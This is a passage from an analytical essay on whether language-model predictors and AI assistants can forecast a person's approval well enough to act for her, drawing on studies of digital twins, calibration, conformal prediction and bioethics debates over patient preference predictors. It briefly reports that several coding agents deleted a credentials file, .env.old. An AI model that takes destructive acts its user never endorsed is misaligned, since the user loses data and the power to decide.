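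The record did help the model rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only their similar demographics, a model might predict 3 for both. Given fuller records, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, so accuracy has not changed, but the person who feels less in control now has the higher prediction.

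The improved correlation is still low. Suppose half of users would endorse an act, and a system predicts approval for half of all users. A correlation of 0.2 would mean the system was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results. The best version reached a correlation of 0.232.

Results are also mixed when models work from a person's own writing, the kind of data that Earp and colleagues want to use. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examines whether models can predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default assumptions. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though within limits. The paper warns that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model is predicting the individual.

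### Which way the errors lean

An error rate is more acceptable if most of the errors are harmless. Peng and colleagues describe five ways their digital twins misrepresented people. The twins varied too little from one another, and their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. They relied on demographic stereotypes. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views far from the centre. Their answers favoured certain opinions. They also behaved more rationally and showed more factual knowledge than people do.

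Some of these distortions would make an assistant act too readily. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of their human counterparts, and they rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. An assistant with the same bias would overestimate how often users approve of it sharing their data, so its mistakes would tend to be false attributions of approval.

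*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models. Its digital twins were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate across 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Of 16 common human biases that appeared in the human data, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced 5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, the best of the six models, reproduced 11.

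One of the missing biases was omission bias, the tendency to mind harm caused by acting more than harm caused by doing nothing. In a scenario that tests for it, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, while the twins of five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A system predicting people's endorsement has to predict these refusals, whether or not people are right to refuse. These models would have recommended vaccinating many people who would say no.

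Better data can reduce some distortions. In Park and colleagues' revised study, a simulation based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the real person on only 61%. With a two-hour interview and a long survey, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64%. The added data did not reduce excess rationality or improve predictions of what people would do in the games, which used real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. For an assistant that buys things, what a user says about herself may therefore be a poor guide to what she would want it to spend.

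### Why knowing more about a person often helps little

Ahn and colleagues explain the weak results by splitting each answer into the question's average and the person's deviation from it. If people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average and one woman rates it at 85, her deviation is 25. A model can score well by getting the 60 roughly right, even if it misses the 25, which is the only part specific to her. Across four datasets, the predicted deviations accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's real deviations. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

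Part of a deviation is noise that no model could predict. The people in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate the size of this noise. They attributed 38.8% of the variation in deviations to noise and only 6.4% to a stable tendency to answer most questions higher or lower than other people do. The remaining 54.8% was stable but varied by question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

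This is partly why a long profile may not help with the old folder. A user's age, personality and politics are weak evidence of whether she wants it. Her past decisions about similar folders, if she has made any, are much better evidence. But the cases where an assistant most needs a prediction often have no close precedent.

The models also failed to use all the information they had. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, a simple statistical method that learned from other people's answers to each question accounted for 9.0% of the variation in deviations, compared with 4.4% for the language model. The statistical method had an advantage because the language model saw no answers to the target questions, but its success shows that the personal records contained useful information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which giving language models examples of a person's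 decisions about which patient should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network that learned from the same 20 examples was right 82.4% of the time when respondents had to choose, and 76.1% when they could be undecided.

A better description of the person can make predictions more accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full transcript of each person's survey answers with a learned summary of the evidence relevant to the task. The share of answers that gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted exactly rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

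Further training on human answers is riskier. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1's predictions after this training varied almost as widely as real people's answers but matched each person's answers less well than before. A developer who checked only how varied the predictions were would have seen this as an improvement.

Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging than these. Their simulation was right 13.5 percentage points more often than guessing the most common answer would have been. Their newer model may explain some of the difference, but their personal data may also have been more closely related to the questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Similarly, the digital twins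 in Ahn and colleagues' analysis did far better on questions about people's own support for policies than on other questions. Personal data seems to help much more when it relates to the question than when it only describes the person in general.

Predicting the average requires other people's answers to the same question. A company with millions of users might know how many of them restore a deleted folder, but nobody has that information for a new kind of act. A language model can still estimate what most people would say. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the model's average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. Its main contribution to predicting endorsement may therefore be a reasonable estimate of the base rate, which someone who knows the user can then adjust.

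People with unusual preferences benefit least from a model's predictions of their choices. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) compared simulated respondents with the later answers of the same people in a long-running survey panel. The simulations did best on questions where people's answers varied little and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers.

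### Preferences that change

A prediction can match what someone said last year and still be wrong about what she wants now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim's review of how stable patients' end-of-life care preferences are. Most patients kept the same preferences over time and as their health changed, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. If 30% of patients changed their minds about a treatment before the decision arose, a predictor that had matched every patient's earlier answer would be wrong about that 30%.

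The medical studies test predictions against people's answers about imagined illnesses. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that preferences can change radically in response to a real one. Asking survivors afterwards does not solve the problem, because they judge the treatment knowing how it turned out. A predictor that correctly predicted 82% of healthy people's answers might therefore have a higher or lower accuracy on the decisions it was built for.

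Working with a predictor may change what people want. In one trial of a care-planning agent, 9 of 15 participants revised their preferences while training it. They may have been thinking seriously about the choices for the first time, in which case the revised preferences are probably better evidence of what they would endorse. But they may have been adjusting to the agent's questions or suggestions.

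### Approval after the fact

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that a user's approval of something an assistant has already done is weak evidence that she would have chosen it. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an outcome is not the one a person chose. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had not made, and some of them mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

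Moral opinions can be vulnerable in the same way. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the statements people had just rated. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

An assistant could produce the same effect without trickery. If it tells a user that it deleted a folder "because you no longer needed it", she may agree and even supply a reason, although she would have said no if it had asked her first. Suppose an assistant's predictions are right 70% of the time, and users later approve of every act they would have endorsed and half of those they would not. They will approve of 85% of its acts, so a developer who treated approval as proof that the predictions were right would estimate an error rate of 15% instead of 30%.

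Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, so these experiments do not show that people will accept any outcome as their own choice. A user whose thesis has been deleted will not believe she wanted that. Such mistakes are most likely with small acts that she doesn't check, which are also the acts that assistants perform most often. A more reliable test is to record the assistant's prediction, ask the user about the act before it happens without revealing the prediction, and compare her answer with it.

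## From average accuracy to confidence in a single case

A system that predicts a user's approval correctly 80% of the time may still be able to act when the threshold is 95%, if it can pick out the predictions that are very likely to be right.

Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 deletions and predicts that the user would approve of every one.

| What the assistant would delete | Number | Chance that she approves | Unendorsed deletions |
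|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 300 | 98% | 6 |
| Old downloads | 400 | 83% | 68 |
| Folders unopened for a year | 300 | 58% | 126 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |

If the assistant gives each kind of deletion the right confidence, it deletes only the temporary files. It then makes 6 errors in 300 acts, with 30% coverage. An assistant that reports 80% for every deletion has the same average accuracy but can never act. Its figure is correct, since she approves of 80% of the deletions, but it doesn't distinguish the temporary files from the folders.

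### Measuring calibration

Researchers check whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy by sorting its predictions into bands of similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. If the assistant reported 93% for the old downloads and the correct figures for everything else, it would be 10 points off on 40% of its predictions, so its expected calibration error would be 0.04.

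By this measure, the assistant that always reports 80% is perfect, but the Brier score distinguishes the two assistants. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for approval, 0 for disapproval), so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The assistant that always reports 80% scores 0.160, and the one that reports the right figure for each kind of deletion scores 0.135.

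The opposite fault is easier to repair. An assistant that reported 70% for temporary files, 60% for downloads and 50% for folders might rank them correctly but would never reach 95%. A developer who found that its "70%" predictions came true 98% of the time could relabel them 98%. As *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, the accuracy of the most confident predictions depends only on how the predictions are ranked by confidence. Relabelling can't help an assistant that gives every case the same number.

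### Calibration on real users

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) measured how well calibrated a language model was when it predicted the reactions of readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The model saw 3 to 72 of a reader's past likes and dislikes of other people's comments, then predicted the reader's reaction to the next comment. The researchers used the probability the model gave its answer as its confidence, and tested the model on 13,759 reactions from 783 readers.

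| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 8B as released | 53.6% | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 8B after training on the task | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

As released, the small open model Ministral 3 8B was about 74% confident on average but right 54% of the time. It was nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so a confidence cut-off would have removed few of its mistakes. Training on 57,185 reactions from other readers almost eliminated the calibration error. But the trained model's average confidence was only about 75%, so many of its predictions would fall below a 95% threshold.

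A model with 3 billion parameters was less accurate than one with 8 billion but better calibrated before training (0.165), so a more accurate model is not always better calibrated. These results come from small models and one website, and may not apply to the largest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, was right 68.7% of the time without special training, but Google's interface doesn't give access to the probabilities needed to measure its calibration.

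A well-calibrated system can also make weak predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) tests a method that accounts for uncertainty about each user's preferences. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the method reduced calibration error from 0.084 to 0.027. Its Brier score improved only from 0.240 to 0.224, still close to the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50%. A calibrated system with the same confidence in every prediction would get that score if it were about 66% confident.

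Some models' stated confidence varies much less than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 across twelve tests, while the share of recommended items that were really in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Those tests concerned facts rather than preferences, but an assistant with the same pattern would be overconfident about unusual requests and underconfident about routine ones. An agent may also need to calibrate several kinds of confidence separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a finding that agents' confidence about whether to use a tool and their confidence in the final answer can err in opposite directions.

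A system's predictions need to be tested even if the user has confirmed what the system inferred about her. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked 899 people to choose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. In one version, participants could keep or remove each inference that a model drew from their choices. This made predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate for the dilemmas but no more accurate for the films. The film participants still preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes and rated the predictions as more accurate.

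### Acting only above a cut-off

Selective prediction means acting on a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a cut-off. The idea dates to at least 1970. A developer can also train a model to decline doubtful cases, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came mostly from better answers rather than better decisions about when to decline.

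*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies a cut-off to an AI assistant's decision about whether to share a user's data with a tool such as a calendar or a banking service. The test used 7,563 decisions by 181 people. OpenAI's o3-mini predicted each decision from the person's earlier ones, a second method used the decisions of similar people, and a third combined the two.

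| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy above the cut-off | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own decisions | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar people's decisions | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The cut-off raised the combined method's accuracy by more than nine points, but left the person to decide nearly three-quarters of the requests. The test was also easier than real use, because it included only cases in which people said they would always or never share the data, and left out answers they gave for one occasion only.

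The gain from answering only when confident can be much smaller. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins of 88 survey workers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A twin answered a question only if the model gave its answer a probability above 75%, which happened 51.1% of the time. On a seven-point scale, these answers were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.47 for the questions the twins left to the workers.

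The twins' average confidence in their answers was 88.8%, which was too high. That confidence implies that about 11.2% of the answers were wrong. But an answer on this scale can be off by at most six points, so an average error of 0.97 means that at least 16% were wrong. Most wrong answers were probably off by much less than six points, so the true share was probably far higher.

A developer also has to choose the cut-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a cautious way to do this. The developer tries each possible cut-off on past cases, counts the errors among the accepted predictions, and works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The developer then picks the cut-off that accepts the most cases while keeping this upper limit below the target.

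Confidence in an observed error rate depends on the number of past cases. If the assistant made 6 errors in 300 past deletions, the developer can be 95% sure that its true error rate is below about 3.9%, which meets a 5% target. With 2 errors in 100, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit is 6.2%, which misses the target. To show an error rate below 1%, the developer would need about 300 cases without an error, and few users will have answered 300 questions about similar acts.

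A 5% limit on errors across all the assistant's acts is also weaker than a 95% threshold for each act. If the assistant deleted the 300 temporary files and 75 of the old downloads, the person would not endorse about 19 of the 375 deletions, or 5%. But each download had only an 83% chance of approval, so the very safe deletions would offset ones that were not justified.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to produce a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps. Applied to predicted endorsement with a 5% error rate, they are:

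1. Collect, for example, 500 past cases in which the user gave her real answer, leaving out any that the model saw in training.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to her real answer from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Find the 476th smallest score, just over 95% of the way up the list. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new act, keep each answer ("she approves" or "she does not") to which the model gives at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

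If the model gives 90% to approval and 10% to disapproval, only approval remains and the assistant acts. If it gives 80% and 20%, both remain and the assistant asks. KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), works this way. The robot acts if only one action remains, and otherwise asks the user to choose.

The set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time even if the model is bad, but a bad model makes the set useless. For the assistant that reports 80% for every deletion, the set would always contain both answers, so the assistant would always ask.

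The 95% is an average over all cases, including those in which the assistant asks instead of acting. A prediction set that contains both answers is never wrong, so all the errors occur in cases where the set contains only one. In 1,000 cases, the method allows about 50 errors. If the assistant acts in only 300 of those cases, up to 50 of its actions, or 17%, could be unendorsed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a version that calibrates separately for each true answer. Here this would limit the false positive rate, so the assistant would do at most about 5% of the acts that the user does not endorse. The share of its acts that are unendorsed would still depend on the base rate. If she endorsed 200 of 1,000 possible acts, the assistant could do 180 of those and 40 of the other 800, and about 18% of its acts would be unendorsed.

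### Averages, individuals and new cases

A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for a particular person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as few patients are that young.

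A method that assumes nothing about the data can guarantee 95% accuracy for every individual only by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Someone with exactly this patient's characteristics might be an exception, no matter how many patients the doctor has seen.

Guaranteeing a low error rate for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients is possible, but it requires a much lower error rate overall. If the method is right 99.5% of the time overall, it makes 5 errors per 1,000 patients. Even if all 5 fell in one group of 100, that group's error rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this. Guarantees for a limited choice of groups, such as patients similar to the one in front of the doctor, are more practical.

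These guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as past ones. If a developer calibrated an assistant on temporary files and old downloads, the guarantee would not cover .env.old, the credentials file that several coding agents deleted. If a predictor were calibrated on the Swiss survey of older people, its guarantee would not cover S, who is much younger.

New users cause the same difficulty. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the permission model was right only 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's decisions, slightly less often than if it had shared everything (69.3%). One participant usually shared data about travel, health and the home but refused to share data about finance, shopping and social life. The model apparently carried over patterns from one group of topics to the other, and was right about this person 49% of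 the time.

An assistant can also bias its own calibration data by asking the person only about doubtful cases. It then never learns which of the acts it was confident enough to do without asking were mistakes. Asking about a few confident cases chosen at random would reveal some of these mistakes.

### The autonomy algorithm

Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would attach a confidence level to its prediction that a patient would consent to a treatment. They imagine a patient who can no longer speak because of brain cancer, and a risky operation that might restore their speech. The algorithm would learn from the health records of patients with tumours who faced a similar operation but could still communicate their choice.

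The system Lamanna and Byrne proposed could also use social media. If people who "liked" a group that campaigns for assisted dying tended to prefer comfort-focused care, a patient's "like" would raise the probability that she would prefer it too. Lamanna and Byrne expected the system to be more accurate than surrogates, but they didn't build or test it.

A confidence figure would help doctors more than a prediction alone, because they could respond differently to 97% than to 60%. But even a calibrated figure can mislead. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study of prostate cancer in which the strongest predictor of a patient's treatment was his doctor's specialty. Patients who saw urologists mostly chose surgery, and patients who saw radiation oncologists mostly chose radiotherapy.

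If 90% of the urologists' patients chose surgery, a prediction of surgery at 90% confidence would be calibrated. But the same patient might have received an equally confident prediction of radiotherapy at the other clinic. The algorithm would be predicting what doctors persuade patients to accept, which may not be what the patients would endorse on reflection. Lamanna and Byrne raise a similar worry about patients who choose a less effective treatment because they understand less about health. They therefore wanted doctors to use the algorithm as an aid and to examine its confidence critically.

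### How errors add up

A single act at 99% confidence carries little risk, but an assistant may act many times a day. At 20 acts a day, it acts 7,300 times a year, and the person would not endorse about 73 of them. The chance of no errors in 100 acts, or five days' work, is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

This doesn't show that 99% is too low. If a false attribution is 99 times as bad as a missed endorsement, the 73 errors harm the user exactly as much as the other 7,227 acts benefit her. If most of the acts are above the threshold, she benefits overall.

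The calculation assumes that losses add up, which is wrong if one error can be catastrophic or make later errors more likely. An assistant might treat every deletion the user did not complain about as evidence of what she wants, so each mistake she missed would make another more likely. Schwager and colleagues gave their models only readers' real past reactions, never the models' own earlier predictions, so they did not measure how errors compound.

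Errors that must never happen require extremely high confidence. To have a 95% chance of making no such error in a year of 7,300 acts, the assistant could be wrong only about once in 142,000 acts. A developer would need more than 400,000 test cases without an error to be 95% sure that the error rate is that low.

### Shared and concentrated errors

All of these figures are for independent errors, but one wrong assumption can cause many errors at once. Suppose a user keeps three copies of her thesis, and the assistant has a 1% chance of wrongly deleting each. The chance of losing all three is one in a million if the errors are independent, but one in a hundred if they all result from the same mistaken belief that she has finished with the thesis. The expected number of wrong deletions is the same either way.

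The same is true across users. If a million people's assistants each do one act with an independent 1% chance of error, about 10,000 people will have an error to undo. If all the assistants share the same flaw, there may be a 99% chance that no assistant errs and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of errors is still 10,000, but no support team could help a million people on the same day. Testing on thousands of users would also reveal little about how often such a flaw occurs, because their assistants would all succeed or fail together.

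Assistants built on the same language model probably share errors. Peng and colleagues suspect that several of their digital twins' distortions, including their political leanings and excessive rationality, came from the underlying model. Learning from similar users can also spread mistakes. In the permission study, o3-mini tended to follow recommendations based on similar people even when they were wrong. These recommendations were wrong 10.5% of the time for the fifth of users whose decisions it predicted worst, compared with 0.5% for the fifth it predicted best.

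Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. The combined method in that study was right 97.6% of the time on average for the users it predicted best and 69.7% for those it predicted worst. Users in the second group had less history for the model to learn from, and their decisions tended to vary more from one subject to another.

Suppose an assistant's error rate is 1% overall but 15% for one user in twenty. At 20 acts a day, each of those users would get about 1,095 unendorsed acts a year, or three a day, while everyone else would get about 19 a year. The average across all users would still be 73. If the assistant reported 99% confidence in each act, it would be calibrated across all its users, but the users with the higher error rate would endorse only 85% of its acts. A typical act for one of them would therefore not meet a 99% threshold.

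One of the social scientists whom Chan and colleagues interviewed wanted digital twins to be "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others". Making predictions worse for the users who are easier to predict would satisfy that demand without helping anyone. A better remedy is to set the confidence cut-off for acting separately for each user, so that the assistant acts less often for people it predicts badly. It would then take fewer actions those people don't want, but they would have to answer more questions than other users.

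## Whether a statistical prediction about a person is enough to act on

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a user would approve of an act, its confidence is calibrated for people like her, and the threshold for acting is 90%. Some people would still object that the assistant has the wrong kind of evidence about her. Philosophers of law illustrate this objection with the gatecrasher case. A hundred people watch a football match, but only five bought tickets, and the other 95 climbed the fence. Nobody recorded who paid. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket. Most people would not hold him liable, even though there is a 95% chance that he didn't pay and a civil claim normally only has to be more likely true than not.

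They would probably feel differently if half the crowd had paid and a witness who is right nine times in ten said he climbed the fence. The chance that he owes the money would be lower, at 90%, but the evidence would be about him. If this reaction is reasonable, a higher probability can't always make up for a lack of evidence about the individual.

### From blue buses to patients

Lawyers call figures like the 95% "naked statistical evidence". Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, argues that predictors of patients' choices face the same problem:

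1. If 90% of unmarried male graduates aged 34 prefer one treatment to another, a survey-based predictor concludes with 90% confidence that a patient of that description does too.
2. Courts mostly refuse to decide cases on statistics alone. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the city's blue buses, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, there is still a 96% chance that the larger company owned the bus, yet most American courts would not find against it. Most legal scholars think that even a 99.9% share would not be enough, and that Jane needs evidence about the particular bus.
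3. A patient could make a similar complaint about a predictor. Imagine that she wrote an advance directive refusing palliative care, and that the hospital's ethics board gives it to her anyway because 99.94% of people like her want it. She can't complain that the care is probably unwanted, since people sometimes misjudge their own preferences and the board may be more likely to be right than her directive.
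4. The two complaints look alike, so whatever explains the one about the bus should also explain the one about the predictor.

The third step is less far-fetched than it sounds. Of a million people like this patient, 600 do not want palliative care. If all 600 refuse it in their directives, and one in fifty of the others refuses it by mistake, 97% of the about 20,600 refusals will be mistakes. A predictor that took her directive into account could therefore still give a 97% probability that she wants the care.

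Sharadin stresses that nobody proposes to override directives in this way, and concludes only that if courts are right to want more than statistics, doctors should too. In that case, no percentage from a survey-based predictor would be enough to act on alone, though the prediction might still support a relative's judgement. If the courts' reluctance is a mistake, the objection fails and the threshold for acting stays where it was. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, shares the unease about using predictors in life-or-death cases, and reports that Sharadin traces it to a worry about disrespecting patients' autonomy.

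The directive example combines a refusal with statistical evidence, which weakens the analogy. If the patient had left no directive, few people would object to giving her palliative care based on a 99.94% chance that she wanted it. If she had refused it in a directive, overriding her would seem wrong even if the board had relied on her private letters instead of statistics. Her refusal therefore seems to explain most of her complaint. But the spectator at the football match never refused anything, so the gatecrasher case still needs an explanation.

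### Evidence that does not depend on the person

One explanation is that the organiser's evidence would have been almost the same whatever this spectator had done. If he had bought a ticket, 94 people would have climbed the fence instead of 95, and the organiser would have sued him anyway. But a witness would probably not have said that the spectator climbed the fence if he had walked in through the gate.

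A predictor that uses only demographic facts fails this test. If S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, had wanted her feeding to continue, she would still have been a married woman of 26, so the prediction would have been the same. A predictor that uses her own letters can pass, since she would probably have written different letters if she had held different views about life support.

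But the letters have to affect the prediction. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a language model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. If the model predicts a refusal because a patient did both, it has used her personal data, but those data have no more to do with her views on life support than her age does. To check for this, a developer could remove every letter that bears on treatment and see whether the prediction changes.

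This explanation does not fit all of people's reactions. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) discusses Mr T, a dying man of 88 who cannot speak and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether Mr T, who is black, would want a feeding tube. Sharadin thinks that most people would let a predictor use a patient's religion but not his preference for American football over basketball, even if both were strongly correlated with treatment choices. Yet Mr T might well have had the same religion if he had wanted less treatment. People probably accept the use of religion because it is often central to who someone is and can be their reason for choosing a treatment.

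If evidence has to depend on the person, acting on demographics alone is wrong however accurate the prediction, while the threshold for acting on someone's letters stays the same. This is too strict as a general rule. Surgeons operate on unconscious strangers because nearly everyone wants to live, and an assistant can delete temporary files because almost nobody wants them. The rule can also lead to more mistakes. If demographics correctly predicted the choices of 97 patients in 100 and letters only 85, relying on the letters would give 12 more patients the wrong treatment, and it is unclear what they would gain from the more personal evidence.

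### Possibilities that remain open

The theory of relevant alternatives, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced in 1976 and David Lewis later developed, offers a different explanation. According to Lewis, a person knows something only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those she may properly ignore. A visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra without checking that it isn't a painted mule, unless she has heard that this zoo has faked animals before.

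*Elusive Consent* applies the same approach to justified beliefs about sexual consent, and notes that Sarah Moss has used it to explain standards of legal proof. It holds that people may normally ignore the possibility that a new partner would only sleep with a Pisces, because hardly anyone has that requirement, but not the possibility that the partner would refuse someone with a sexually transmitted infection. Guerrero argues that high stakes call for stronger evidence. *Elusive Consent* similarly holds that high stakes make more remote possibilities relevant, but it also offers rules for working out which ones to check.

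Under one of Lewis's rules, a person who may not ignore one possibility may not ignore others that closely resemble it. Five spectators did pay, and the organiser has no evidence distinguishing this man from them, so he can't ignore the possibility that this man paid. Similarly, if one in ten women like S would want the feeding, a demographic predictor gives her doctors no reason to ignore the possibility that S would.

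An email in which S said she would never want a feeding tube could also be misleading, because she may have been joking, changed her mind later, or had a different illness in mind. Her relatives can check each of these possibilities by looking at the date, the recipient and the rest of the conversation, whereas the one-in-ten figure gives them no specific possibility to check.

The relevant alternative for the credentials file .env.old was that it held the only copy of something still in use. An agent could have tested that by searching for another copy. A developer could require a check like this before every deletion, however confident the agent is.

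On this view, a system that has not ruled out the relevant alternatives may not act, however confident it is. Once it has ruled them out, the ordinary threshold applies. It is hard to decide which alternatives are relevant. Another of Lewis's rules is that nobody may properly ignore a possibility that people in the conversation are considering. Under that rule, a relative could block any decision by raising a new doubt, and a language model can produce many doubts about any file. Somebody has to decide which doubts to check, and that decision will depend partly on how probable and how serious each one is.

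### Predictors trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues designed their personalised predictor, the P4, partly to answer these objections, since its evidence would come from the patient herself. Some critics also object that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this holds the predictor to a higher standard than relatives. We accept a husband's accurate report of what his wife told him she wanted, even if he doesn't understand her reasons.

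Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, agree that critics should not hold language models to a higher standard than human surrogates, but think the models fail even the human standard. A relative whose view on prolonging life changed with a doctor's phrasing would not be kept as a surrogate, and models sometimes change their answers in this way. Better models might fix this, but Starke and Jox also argue that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. If they are right, no level of accuracy would entitle a predictor to make the decision.

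Starke and Jox doubted that limiting the predictor to an advisory role would help. If relatives knew it was more accurate than they were, they would find it very hard to go against it, and "de facto, the P4 will decide". Starke and Jox nevertheless thought researchers should test whether such predictors work, and they later helped build the Swiss one that predicted people's choices about resuscitation.

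#### Annoni on autonomy

The bioethicist Annoni objects to the goal of prediction itself. McFarland summarises the argument in *AI-powered psychotherapy as a model for improving disclosure and substitute judgment* as the claim that satisfying a patient's preferences is not the same as respecting her autonomy. Marchegiani quotes Annoni's requirement that the patient must have expressed those preferences "through some specific act of self-determination", such as writing an advance directive. When S wrote in an email that hospitals frighten her, she revealed an attitude but did not decide anything. Similarly, a pollster who is 99% sure how someone would vote still cannot cast the vote for her.

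If Annoni is right, no probability is high enough for a prediction to count as the patient's own decision, but that doesn't mean doctors should ignore the prediction. S can no longer make a decision, and her husband's guess would not be her own decision either. Her doctors may still have good reason to choose the treatment that fits her values. Enoch would say that this choice serves nonalienation but not sovereignty.

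A patient could also meet the requirement by deciding in advance that she wants her doctors to use a predictor. Earp and colleagues suggest offering people this choice, and many might accept. In a survey of 1,169 people reported in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% said they would want a predictor to help with decisions if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% said they would not. But nobody asked S, and concluding that she would have agreed because 78.9% of other people did would be another use of naked statistical evidence.

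#### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's emails and messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her relatives and doctors should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model will predict from patterns in the population, but its answer will sound specific to her.

The main example is Alice, who might survive a car crash on life support but would be completely paralysed. In one version, she told a close friend a month before the crash that she could imagine nothing worse. A model trained on her messages would predict that she would refuse life support, but her relatives would learn more from the conversation, which was recent, private and serious. In another version, Alice had spent most of her life in a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and had lately begun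 to confide her doubts to a friend. The model's prediction would probably match the church's view, because that view appears far more often in her messages.

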